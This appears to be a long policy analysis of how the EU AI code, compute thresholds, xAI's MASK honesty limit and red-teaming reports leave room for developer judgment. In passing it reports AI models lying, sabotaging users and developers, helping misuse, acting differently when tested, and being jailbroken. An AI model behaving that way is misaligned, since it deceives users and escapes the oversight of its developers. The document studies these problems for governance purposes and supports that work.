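Measure 4.1 limits this freedom considerably by requiring the tiers to be "measurable". A threshold written only in words, such as "gives significant help to a novice making a biological weapon", does not obviously qualify. Suppose two companies adopt that wording and run the same trial, in which 10% of novices complete a set of laboratory tasks without the model and 18% complete them with it. One company has defined "significant" as doubling the success rate, so its model stays below the tier. The other leaves the decision to a panel of biologists, who consider an 8-point rise significant, so its model reaches the tier even though both companies measured the same effect.

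The code is less strict about how companies estimate the likelihood and severity of a harm. Measure 3.4 allows purely verbal answers, such as "moderate", or "unlikely" combined with "high" impact. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) criticises the code for giving companies too little guidance on turning its requirements into working risk management. In *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, GovAI, a research centre, finds that providers have "considerable discretion" and that their biological risk evaluations are hard to compare because methods, baselines and reporting formats differ.

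The experts who led the drafting have a reasonable answer. They expected the chapter to cover only about 5 to 15 companies, whose models change quickly, and they recommended regular reviews, for example every two years. Signatories must also interpret the code's terms in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. A company that defined "significant" so that no model could reach the tier would struggle to defend that reading. Each company must also send the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. Together, these would make up much of a safety case.

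### What the AI Office can enforce

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) explains that the Commission, through the AI Office, can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists recalls of models among the possible actions. On 31 July, two days before these powers took effect, Daws's *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (2026) reported that OpenAI had outlined how its work matched the code.

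Martino Lena writes that signing the code creates "a presumption of compliance", but *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) confirms that only harmonised standards do. Companies may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, but the AI Office can still disagree.

The AI Office will find it easier to pursue a company for skipping a promised test than for misjudging a risk. If a company promised to test a model before release and did not, the AI Office can establish that from documents. If the company tested the model and judged an 8-point rise acceptable, officials have to argue that its criterion was not "appropriate", with no official figure to compare it against. The public can check even less, because the AI Office receives the full reports while everyone else gets summarised versions "as necessary", which may show only that the company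 found the risk acceptable.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (28 October 2026) gives detailed guidance on the related question of who inside a company is responsible for risk. It interprets Commitment 8 of the code by considering the ordinary meaning of the text, the surrounding law and the purpose of each term, and by comparing the commitment with good practice in other safety-critical industries. It concentrates on Measure 8.1, which it finds most in need of clarification, and turns its interpretation into a checklist. The measure divides responsibility into overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that it is managed adequately.

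This part of the code was already fairly easy to verify. For example, one way to satisfy Measure 8.1 includes giving the monitoring role to an executive who does not also run research or product development. Two assessors with the company's organisation chart would nearly always agree on whether it had done so. The checklist should make them agree more often, but they cannot use it to judge whether the executive's idea of acceptable risk is a good one.

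### A public list of developers' choices

In an article from 2 November, Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office maintain a public taxonomy of the points at which developers make value judgements, from identifying risks to monitoring a released model. Developers would state what they decided at each point and why, but the AI Office would not dictate their decisions.

The article gives an example of a scoring choice that is easy to miss in a technical report. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse dangerous requests, which made its dangerous capabilities hard to test. OpenAI counted refusals as successes, assuming the model could have done the task. Suppose a hypothetical model completes 40 of 100 dangerous tasks, fails 30 and refuses 30, and the company's risk tier begins at 60%. Counting refusals as successes raises the model's score from 40% to 70%, which places it in that tier.

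| Treatment of refusals | Score | Tier reached? |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 40% | No |
| Leave out | 57% | No |
| Count as successes | 70% | Yes |

OpenAI made the cautious choice and disclosed it. Another company could leave refusals out, report 57% against the same threshold and look safer. The threshold is precise and "measurable", but the verdict depends on how refusals are treated, which the threshold doesn't specify. Under the taxonomy, both companies would have to report in the same place how they treated refusals, so officials could see the difference and recalculate the scores.

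The proposal would help less with decisions that can't be reduced to a scoring rule. Martino Lena also cites OpenAI's decision to release GPT-6 Astra with the model's alignment as the main safeguard, even though its reasoning had become harder to monitor. A company could enter "we judged the remaining risk acceptable" for a decision like that, and the article deliberately leaves open what counts as an adequate justification. The AI Office could require each entry to name the result that would have changed the company's mind, without setting the standard itself. For GPT-6 Astra, that might be the minimum share of hidden misbehaviour that monitors had to catch before OpenAI would release the model.

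## Numerical thresholds: training compute and benchmark scores

One way to make a vague term such as "acceptable" more precise is to replace it with a number. Lawmakers in the European Union and California have used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations performed to train a model. xAI, which develops the Grok models, used a score on an honesty test. Both numbers removed some vagueness, but somebody still had to decide what to count, and neither measures danger directly.

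### One model, two lines

The EU AI Act places extra duties on models with "high-impact capabilities", which it defines as capabilities that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models (quoted in Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general-purpose AI obligations*). Assessors could disagree about which models meet this definition, so the Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26, and most of its duties also depend on the developer's revenue, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains.

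Engineers usually estimate training compute with a short formula:

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and $D$ is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training data. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would need

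$$6 \times (4 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) = 3.6 \times 10^{25}$$

This is well above the European threshold but only about a third of the way to the Californian one, so the EU would presume that the model poses systemic risk, while California would not count it as a frontier model.

The formula can also give too high a figure, because many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. If this one used 40 billion of its 400 billion, the true figure would be about 3.6 × 10^24 operations. That is below both legal thresholds, which count operations rather than parameters, but an outsider who knew only the advertised parameter count would overestimate the compute tenfold.

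A European developer can contest the presumption, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, such as the size of its data set. It can therefore rely on the threshold in ordinary cases and use the vague definition in unusual ones.

### What counts as training?

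The formula covers only the initial training on text. Developers also use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks successfully, and they have other models write some of the training text (synthetic data). Suppose the reinforcement learning for the 400-billion-parameter model takes 4 × 10^25 operations, and a larger model, with 1.5 trillion parameters, writes 10 trillion of the training tokens. Writing takes about two operations per parameter per token, so the synthetic data adds another 3 × 10^25 operations.

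| What the developer counts | Total | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial training | 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Initial training and reinforcement learning | 7.6 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Both, plus synthetic data | 1.06 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

SB 53's definition, reproduced by Counsel Stack, includes reinforcement learning and later fine-tuning but doesn't mention synthetic data. The developer could therefore reasonably leave out the compute used to generate that data, report 7.6 × 10^25 operations and stay below the threshold. A regulator might reply that generating the data was part of the "original training run", which the definition includes.

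The EU has gone further in settling what counts as training compute. In July 2025 the European Commission (2025) published guidelines with an annex on the subject. Providers must count everything that contributes directly to updating a model's parameters, including synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. The guidelines are not binding, but Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* notes that the Commission will base its enforcement on them. The same training could therefore count as 1.06 × 10^26 operations in the EU and 7.6 × 10^25 in California.

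It is harder to decide when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new model, which the guidelines, as quoted by PYMNTS, call "a difficult question with potentially large economic implications". The European Commission now sets the threshold at one third of the original model's training compute, high enough that it expects most fine-tuning to stay free of these duties. For the example model, one third is about 3.5 × 10^25. If two companies modified the model one after the other, using 3 × 10^25 each, neither would reach the threshold, although together they would have added more than half of the original compute.

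Developers can train a small model to imitate a large one, which takes far less compute than training the large one did. The EU has closed this loophole with guidelines that count the large model's compute toward the small model's total, as Technology's Legal Edge explains.

### An exact figure that few people can see

Two engineers with the training logs should agree closely on a model's training compute once they know which computation to include. In the EU, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10^25 floating-point operations or expecting to reach them, and must supply its estimate and the method it used, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

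People without the logs disagree widely about how many models meet the threshold. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* states that no current model does, because 10^26 is "several orders of magnitude" above current models. That gap is hard to believe, because it would put the best models at around 10^23 operations, far too few for the EU's systemic risk rules. *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, an explainer, states that three models meet the law's thresholds, but it isn't fully reliable either. It describes a power for the Attorney General to adjust the definition of a large developer, which lawmakers had removed from the bill, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 53 APCP Analysis* (2025). OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have all published frameworks for SB 53, which suggests that they at least expect the law to cover them.

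Compute thresholds also go out of date. As training methods improve, developers can build a more capable model with the same compute, so a fixed threshold will miss models it was meant to cover. As chips get cheaper, more companies will exceed it with models that are no longer remarkable. The initial choice of number is also partly a matter of judgment. The European Commission's working paper proposed 10^22 operations for the lower threshold, at which a model counts as "general-purpose", according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The final figure is ten times higher, at 10^23, according to the Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

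### xAI's limit on lying

A benchmark score seems more closely related to safety than training compute is, because it measures what a model does. xAI's *Risk Management Framework*, dated 20 August 2025, gives a dishonesty rate of "less than 1 out of 2 on MASK" as the company's criterion for accepting the risk of loss of control.

MASK contains 1,000 questions. For each one, the tester puts the model in a situation that encourages it to lie, asks separately what it believes, and compares the answers. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on LessWrong, reproduces an example in which the model plays a marketing assistant at San Diego Zoo and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. If the model tells the tourist yes but answers no to a neutral question, MASK counts this as a lie.

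The dishonesty rate is the share of all questions on which the model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it. A refusal or an evasive answer therefore lowers the rate just as a truthful answer does. According to the post, Grok 2 lied on 63% of the questions, was honest on 14% and did something else, such as evade, on 23%. When it took a clear position, it lied about 82% of the time (63 out of 77). If xAI had trained it to evade instead of lie on 14% of the questions, its dishonesty rate would have fallen to 49%, which is within the limit, without any more truthful answers. An evasion is usually better than a lie, but a reader of the limit might well assume that a model that meets it tells the truth more than half the time.

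The post said a 50% limit would be "far too high" even if MASK measured something relevant. xAI gave no reason in the framework for choosing 50%.

In its *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), xAI suggested that the coding model's 71.9% score might be partly due to its safety training, which teaches the model to answer everything except clearly prohibited requests. That is plausible because refusals lower the score. xAI's defence that the model was for coding is weaker, because xAI explained earlier in the card that it ran these tests since people could also use the model for general-purpose chat, and the framework's limit had no exception for coding models. xAI had not replied to the criticism when *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* reappeared on Substack the following week.

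### Which version has to pass?

The limit specifies the score precisely, but not what xAI has to test. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (September 2025) gave four results for one model, which xAI tested with and without reasoning, and with and without a short added instruction to be truthful. Users can choose whether to run the model with reasoning.

| Grok 4 Fast | Dishonesty rate | Below one half? |
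|---|---|---|
| With reasoning | 47% | Yes |
| With reasoning and the instruction | 21% | Yes |
| Without reasoning | 63% | No |
| Without reasoning, with the instruction | 54% | No |

Grok 4 Fast passed easily if the limit applies to the model at its best, but failed if it applies to every mode that xAI offers. xAI advised developers to switch on reasoning and include such an instruction where truthfulness matters, but didn't discuss whether the mode without reasoning met its limit. One passage of the document says that xAI had implemented the instruction, while another says that the deployed version did not include it.

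The next case shows the danger of false precision, which means giving a figure more exactly than the measurement supports. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reported 49% for the version that reasons before answering. With 1,000 questions, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points either way:

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.49 \times 0.51}{1000}} \approx 0.031$$

The model could easily have scored above 50% on a different set of 1,000 similar questions. The 71.9% result is 22 points over the limit, so a different set would almost certainly not have brought it below 50%.

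xAI's framework had a second number, for misuse. Models had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. The LessWrong post pointed out that xAI had not specified whether this included jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The Grok 4.1 results show how much this could matter. The filter that screens users' questions missed 3% of restricted biology questions, but 20% when the tester added an attack. The model itself may refuse some of what the filter misses, so these are not the rates that the limit is about. If the filter were the only safeguard, though, the product would pass without attacks and fail with them.

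### From lying under pressure to losing control

The more serious objection concerns validity. xAI used MASK to judge the risk that people lose control of an AI system, but critics doubted that MASK had much to do with that risk.

The LessWrong post argued that MASK mostly tests whether a model will lie because its instructions push it to. The assistant in the zoo scenario lies to please its employer, not to pursue its own aims. A model with hidden aims could get an excellent score, because it would have a reason to behave honestly during tests so that its developer would release it. One commenter added that models would easily recognise the zoo scenario as a test. xAI conceded part of this, writing in the framework that a model may change its behaviour if it recognises a test.

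xAI's case for the benchmark was that a tendency to deceive could make loss of control more likely. This is reasonable as far as it goes. A model that lies on 72% of questions under mild pressure is probably a poor source of information about its own work, which makes it harder to supervise. A high score is therefore a useful warning, but a low one is only weak evidence of safety.

Nobody had a much better number. The post said that no existing benchmark could give much evidence against catastrophic misalignment. It favored safeguards that would work even if a model were misaligned, along with alignment audits. In June 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* still said that metrics for loss of control "do not yet exist".

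### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

MASK is one of many benchmarks with a validity problem. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 articles about language model benchmarks from leading conferences, with experts coding how each article defined and measured its subject. It warns that when tasks are weakly linked to what they are supposed to measure, the result can be unsupported scientific claims and misdirected policy. It also offers a checklist for benchmark designers.

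*Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) examined how closely safety benchmark scores follow general capability. The researchers combined each model's results on ordinary ability tests into a single capability score and found that scores on many safety benchmarks correlated highly with it. A developer could therefore make a model more capable in general, see its "safety" score rise, and misleadingly present this as progress on safety. With a hypothetical correlation of 0.9, capability alone would account for 81% of the variation in safety scores (0.9 squared).

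A benchmark that correlates highly with capability adds little to what the capability score already shows. It may still have some value, since more capable models may be safer in some respects. Several of the same researchers later created MASK, which tries to separate honesty from knowledge by comparing a model's statements with its own beliefs, so a model that states a false belief does not count as lying. In this respect, xAI's choice of MASK was one of the better ones available.

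Later work has put the question in more general terms. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) sets out two conditions. Benchmarks that claim to measure the same thing should give similar results (convergent validity), and the pattern of results should distinguish that thing from others (discriminant validity). The simplest model treats each score as a mixture of a shared trait and an error:

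$$x_i = \lambda_i f + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $x_i$ is a model's score on benchmark $i$, $f$ is the trait, such as honesty, $\lambda_i$ is how strongly the benchmark reflects the trait, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the error, meaning everything else that affects the score. If the scores and the trait are standardized and the errors are uncorrelated, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their $\lambda$ values. Two good honesty tests with $\lambda$ values of 0.9 and 0.8 would correlate at 0.72. A test that barely reflected honesty, with a $\lambda$ of 0.1, would correlate with the better one at only 0.09, even if it were called an honesty test. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (September 2026) adapts the same two ideas to examine 56 benchmarks.

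xAI's own results allow a crude version of this check. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), the company also reported an audit that put models in simulated situations designed to bring out bad behaviour.

| | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1 | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonesty rate on MASK | 43% | 46% to 49% | 27% (modified version) |
| Subversive behaviour against the user | 23% | 22% | 14% |
| Subversive behaviour against xAI | 12% | 12% | 4% |
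| Cooperation with misuse when the system prompt encourages it | 16% | 20% | 32% |

Grok 4.20 lied less and sabotaged less, which is mild evidence in favor of MASK. But it was much more willing to help with misuse when its system prompt (the standing instructions from whoever deploys it) encouraged this. xAI attributed this willingness to better instruction-following, which it thought might also explain the improvement in honesty. A single change may have improved the score that xAI used as its criterion while making the model more dangerous in another way. Three models are far too few to establish a pattern, and xAI had modified MASK for the newest one.

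### From a limit to an "overall judgment"

xAI kept the limit of one half in xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), which it updated in December and described as complying with SB 53. Since SB 53 penalises developers that break their own frameworks, the number could now have had legal consequences.

The next version, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), took effect on 30 June. It does not include MASK and sets no numerical limits. xAI commits to releasing a model only if its systemic risks are "acceptable". The framework mentions risk tiers and "appropriate safety margins" but gives no figures for either, and the final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence".

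This change is defensible. Critics had said that a single benchmark was the wrong way to assess misalignment, and the new framework draws on more kinds of evidence, including red-teaming in controlled environments and monitoring after release. But the framework doesn't name a result that would stop a release, so if xAI published another result of 71.9%, outsiders could no longer point to a rule it had broken.

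xAI still reports a score, but from a different test. In July, xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) gave a dishonesty rate of 0.67% on "MASK-Rectified", which does not count an answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. xAI described the score as a "release indicator rather than a pass/fail result". For Grok 4.6 in August, the rate was 1.90%, according to xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), which xAI revised five days later to correct several results, including this one.

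The complaint behind the new scoring is fair, since an actor who plays a liar is not lying. However, somebody has to decide when role-play is obvious, and a real tourist who bought a ticket to see mammoths would be misled either way. Scores under the new method also can't be meaningfully compared with the old limit. A drop from 27% to 0.67% could reflect a more honest model, a more lenient test or both, and xAI did not publish a score on the original MASK that would help separate these explanations.

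A developer that can choose the test, the version and the scoring can make almost any limit easy to meet. Even without deliberate gaming, a score tends to become less informative once developers train models to improve it, as the LessWrong post warned about MASK. A useful limit would therefore need to name the version of the test, cover every mode on sale, state how to treat evasions and allow for the margin of error. Some questions would also need to stay secret so that developers could not train on them.

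xAI's crude limit was at least easy for outsiders to check. The trouble came mostly from treating a score below 50% as a sign that the risk was acceptable. The EU uses its compute threshold more modestly. A model that crosses 10^25 operations has to undergo a risk assessment, while one that stays below the line gets no certificate of safety.

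## "Red teaming" as evidence of safety

A benchmark such as MASK uses the same questions for every model, so it can miss any failure its designers did not think of. In red teaming, testers search one system for ways to make it fail and change their approach as they learn. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists this adaptability as a key advantage over benchmarks. Adaptability also makes the results harder to interpret, because testers who found nothing may have spent months on skilled work or only one afternoon.

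### From war games to chatbots

The idea behind red teaming is centuries old. By the 1960s the US military was using the term "red team" for a group that modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour, while a "blue team" represented the United States (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, 2024). Computer security specialists then adopted the term for exercises in which they look at an organisation as an attacker would. Earlier writers cited in the paper warned that red teaming "is not an audit", and that people may share less about weaknesses if they treat it as one.

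Few AI researchers knew the term "red teaming" when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025). Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to then. The term's meaning had also widened. Axios' *What Biden's plan to rely on ethical hacking for AI safety leaves out* (2023) said that red teaming in AI included any programme that lets users test which prompts might produce bad outputs.

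### What the definitions require

The best-known official definition comes from the Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which called AI red teaming "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". The order added that the testing "often" takes place in a controlled environment and with the developer's help, and that dedicated teams using adversarial methods "most often" do it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but NIST's glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* keeps the first sentence of the definition. The table compares both versions with the description of a red team in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

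| Question | Executive order | NIST glossary | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests? | "Most often" dedicated red teams | Open, but "often" with the developer | "A group of evaluators" |
| For how long? | Open | Open | Open |
| With what access? | Open | Open | Open |
| Against which harms? | Examples, including discriminatory outputs and misuse | "Flaws and vulnerabilities" | Vulnerabilities, limitations and potential misuse |
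| What counts as a failure? | Open | Open | Open |

"Often" and "most often" describe what testers usually do without requiring it. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy noted that the order's definition was not limited to security and did not necessarily require adversarial attacks. Even specialists can miss this, and Carnegie Mellon University's (2024) summary of the order included "using adversarial methods" in the definition, as if every exercise had to use them.

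Two employees of the company that sells the document checker could spend an afternoon trying 20 forged passports from a prepared list, and that would count as red teaming under NIST's definition. So would a month of testing by a group of former forgers with access to the source code.

### The "security theater" critique

Feffer and colleagues asked whether red teaming was concrete enough for regulators to build rules on. They examined six exercises, covering GPT-4, Bing Chat, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Anthropic's Claude and several models at DEF CON, and surveyed 104 research papers.

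The exercises had little in common. Crowdsourced testers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on each task, while two developers reported six or seven months of testing before release. Some experts could use versions of the model without safety guardrails. One exercise tested for national security risks, while others tested for "harmful" behaviour in general. Testers who were short of time sometimes kept returning to harms that were easy to produce, so harder ones could go untested.

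All six exercises found problems, and none led the developer to withhold the model. The developers may have fixed the problems before release, but their public accounts were often too vague to tell. Only half of the exercises led to published examples of the harmful behaviour.

The paper's title asks whether red teaming is a "silver bullet" or "security theater", meaning a visible precaution that reassures people without protecting them much. Feffer and colleagues see value in the practice because in every case it revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They call it theatre only when people offer loosely defined red teaming as the answer to every safety concern.

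The six cases came from news stories and public reports, so they may miss better work that companies do in private, as Feffer and colleagues acknowledge. Their survey also somewhat exaggerates the confusion over the term. They write that researchers described all these approaches as red teaming, but they also searched for papers on "jailbreaks" and included them as similar in spirit, so some of the variety comes from their own broad use of the word.

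They proposed a bank of questions for future exercises. Before testing, a team should decide which version of the system it will attack, with which safeguards, for which threat, and what would count as success. It should then record who took part and what instructions, tools and access they had. The final report should cover at least the resources used, whether the exercise met its goals, what the developer did about the findings, and which other evaluations the system underwent.

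### What later work adds

Later research largely supports the critique. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, red-teaming results can depend heavily on the team's members and instructions, the number of attack rounds and the tools the model can use. Some researchers doubt that the results are reproducible at all.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) agrees that people use the term too broadly, but tries to establish when the attack success rate, a common red-teaming result, can count as a measurement of safety. If attacks succeed 5% of the time on one model and 10% on another, the first model is not necessarily safer, because its testers may have been less skilled or tried to elicit something harder.

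*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) observes that red-teaming exercises end as soon as harmful content appears, and that reports rarely compare the result with what a motivated person could do using ordinary web search. Without that comparison, a reader cannot tell whether a "failure" made anyone more able to cause harm. Feffer and colleagues' questions give little attention to this gap.

*Security practices in AI development* (2025) takes up the idea of theatre and argues that announcements about red teaming help companies show that they are already dealing with public concerns. That would explain why companies like to use the term in press releases, but it is not evidence that the testing was poor.

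### Two system cards from September 2026

The table compares how outside testers tried to get around the models' safeguards against misuse, as described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1. The companies published these cards in the first three days of September 2026. Both have since released newer models, including those Anthropic announced in November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

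| Question | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Who tested? | Four private organisations, not named | Trajectory Labs, 10a Labs and Gray Swan |
| How much effort? | Not stated | Trajectory Labs: about 74 hours and over 6,500 requests; 10a Labs: over 6,700 prompts |
| What access? | A test interface that showed where safeguards had blocked a request | Little detail |
| Which harms? | Behaviour that OpenAI's policies prohibit, including cyberattacks | Mainly cyberattacks |
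| What counts as a failure? | A jailbreak that gets past the policies and leaves the model able to do the task | Graded by capability gained, breadth, ease of use in an attack and ease of discovery |
| Result | No jailbreak met the criteria | No "critical severity" jailbreak; 11 candidate breaks |

Anthropic discloses more about who did the testing and how much they did, while OpenAI discloses more about what the testers could see. Even so, Anthropic's figure of 74 hours doesn't show how the work was divided, since it could mean one person working for two weeks or ten people working for a day.

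OpenAI does quantify part of its own automated testing, at about 200,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to running 1,000 chips for more than eight days. Its internal testers could often read the model's reasoning and the company's safeguard policies. They found new jailbreaks that produced help with developing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), and OpenAI added mitigations. The four outside organisations had less access and found nothing that met the criteria. The difference could come from access, effort or what OpenAI counted, but someone who read only the outside result would not know about the jailbreaks found internally.

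### Eleven breaks or none

The candidate breaks in Claude Fable 5.1 show how much depends on the definition of failure. The same 11 sessions give three different totals.

| What counts as a failure | Total |
|---|---|
| The testers report a possible break | 11 |
| The testers end up with a working exploit, with or without other help | 4 |
| Fable 5.1 produces a working exploit on its own | 0 |

Anthropic says one of the 11 consisted of finding and fixing a flaw, which its policy permits, and the other ten involved only permitted requests. In the four sessions that led to an exploit, a second, weaker model supplied the critical steps. This is a fair reason not to call them jailbreaks, but the exploit would matter more to the owner of an attacked computer than which model finished it.

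Anthropic adds that it expects weaker models to do about as well unaided. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* calls for this type of comparison, although Anthropic gives an expectation rather than a test result. It did publish enough detail for readers to choose which row of the table to use.

### What a clean result is worth

If attempts to get past a safeguard are independent and equally likely to succeed, testers whose $n$ attempts all fail can rule out, with 95% confidence, only success rates above about $3/n$. The same arithmetic applies to the driver tests, where a company needed 29 drivers without a failure to demonstrate 90% controllability.

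After 50 failed attempts, the true success rate could still be about 6%. After 6,500, it could be about 0.046%, or 1 in 2,200. At that rate, someone who made 10,000 attempts would have a 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

This calculation simplifies real testing. One serious attempt may take hundreds of requests, so 6,500 requests are far fewer than 6,500 attempts. Good testers also improve as they go, which makes their later failures more informative. And the calculation covers only the kinds of attack they tried. It still gives a rough idea of how strong the evidence is, but a reader who knows only that a model "was red-teamed" has no value of $n$ to put into it. That reader can conclude that somebody tested some version of the system for flaws, but not that the testers looked for the harm the reader cares about or that the developer fixed what they found.

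Reassuring red-teaming results can quickly become outdated, as they did for Claude Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1. In June 2026 Anthropic reported internal and external red teaming of the model's cyber safeguards. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that by 1 July a jailbreak had prompted US export controls, and Anthropic was bringing the model back with a new filter that blocks the technique "in over 99% of cases".

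In September, Anthropic wrote that it still had no evidence of a critical severity jailbreak for Fable 5. On its scale, then, a jailbreak that leads a government to restrict a model is not necessarily critical. Anthropic's example of a critical jailbreak is easy to find, easy to turn into an attack and effective across many tasks on a model that adds a lot to an attacker's abilities. The scale is sensible, but people who see only the word "critical" may well set the threshold elsewhere.

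### The replies of developers and testers

Neither company claims that red teaming proves a model safe. OpenAI writes that some widely usable jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind, and Anthropic does not expect its filters to be perfectly robust. Six days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI amended the card's section on alignment to explain that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". These warnings are clear, but a shorter account can easily omit them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, for example, refers to "rigorous testing, internal and external red-teaming, and remediation".

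Testers also argue that nobody can fully script an open-ended search. If a developer tells them exactly what to try, they will mostly find problems the developer already suspected. Feffer and colleagues accept this but add that overly loose instructions can make the exercise less relevant to real use. Microsoft's testers describe a middle course in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025). They plan each operation around a shared model of threats and imitate real attacks on the whole product, not just the AI model inside it. A team can therefore fix its goals, access and definition of failure in advance while leaving the testers free to improvise.

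Secrecy is a stronger defence for some omissions than for others. OpenAI's card summarises a longer internal report, which contains information that could help attackers. Feffer and colleagues agree that publishing examples can be dangerous, but consider the cost of an exercise fairly safe to disclose. The same seems true of the number of hours. A firm that keeps a collection of working jailbreaks might have good reason to stay anonymous, although the three that tested Fable 5.1 did not. (Developers usually choose their outside testers, so whether such firms count as independent is a separate question.)

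### Attempts at a standard

The 2023 executive order told federal agencies to develop guidelines for AI red teaming, and much of the work fell to NIST. Feffer and colleagues found that when NIST asked for comments, even companies with red-teaming experience wanted more concrete guidance. The order's revocation ended that instruction.

In April 2025 ISO and IEC registered a project for a technical specification on red teaming, ISO/IEC 42119-7. DIN, the German standards body, gives the same starting date in its entry, *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*. The specification is due to cover definitions, planning, methods and the reporting of findings for all types of AI system. Its stated scope is to provide guidance, so a company may be able to cite the finished document without having met any fixed requirement.

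A companion document, ISO/IEC 42119-8, may be stricter, since ISO describes it as containing requirements as well as guidance. Singapore proposed it, according to Indiplomacy (2026), and it covers quality assessment, including safety, for systems that take in and produce text. A working group has prepared a draft. ISO says the draft builds on "existing standards" and lists 42119-7 among them, although 42119-7 is unfinished.

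Drafters will have to decide what counts as a complete exercise. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) argues that AI red teaming has no coherent theoretical foundation, but that in practice its main aim is "coverage" of everything that could go wrong with a system. Nobody has a full list of possible harms, so testers cannot report what percentage they covered, but they can name the areas they knowingly left out, as Feffer and colleagues recommend.

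A useful report on the document checker could be as short as this: "Two outside firms spent 60 person-hours attacking version 3 with a customer's level of access. They counted every accepted forgery as a failure, found 14 ways to get one through, and confirmed that 11 no longer work. They did not test driving licences." This reveals no attack techniques, and a bank could learn from it that three of the 14 ways still work.

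## "Independent" audits under the White House accord of September 2026

AI developers usually choose the outside firms that test their models by attacking them. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which the six companies promised to have outsiders check their safety controls as well. The accord has one page of commitments and one page of signatures (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

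The accord's title is itself poorly worded. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #83* that the accord uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, whereas researchers mostly use "superintelligence" for AI that far surpasses humans. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" and gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*.

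### Four layers on one page

The accord describes four layers of controls and audits. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the first three at length.

| Layer | What each company promises | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Controls | "Robust internal controls" to monitor models' capabilities and alignment | Which results should trigger action |
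| Internal team | A team to ensure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Whether the team can stop a release |
| Outside check | Assessments by an "independent external auditor or evaluator" | Who qualifies, what they can see, how often they check and whether anyone outside the company sees the report |
| Board | An "independent committee" of directors to oversee the other layers | What makes a director independent |

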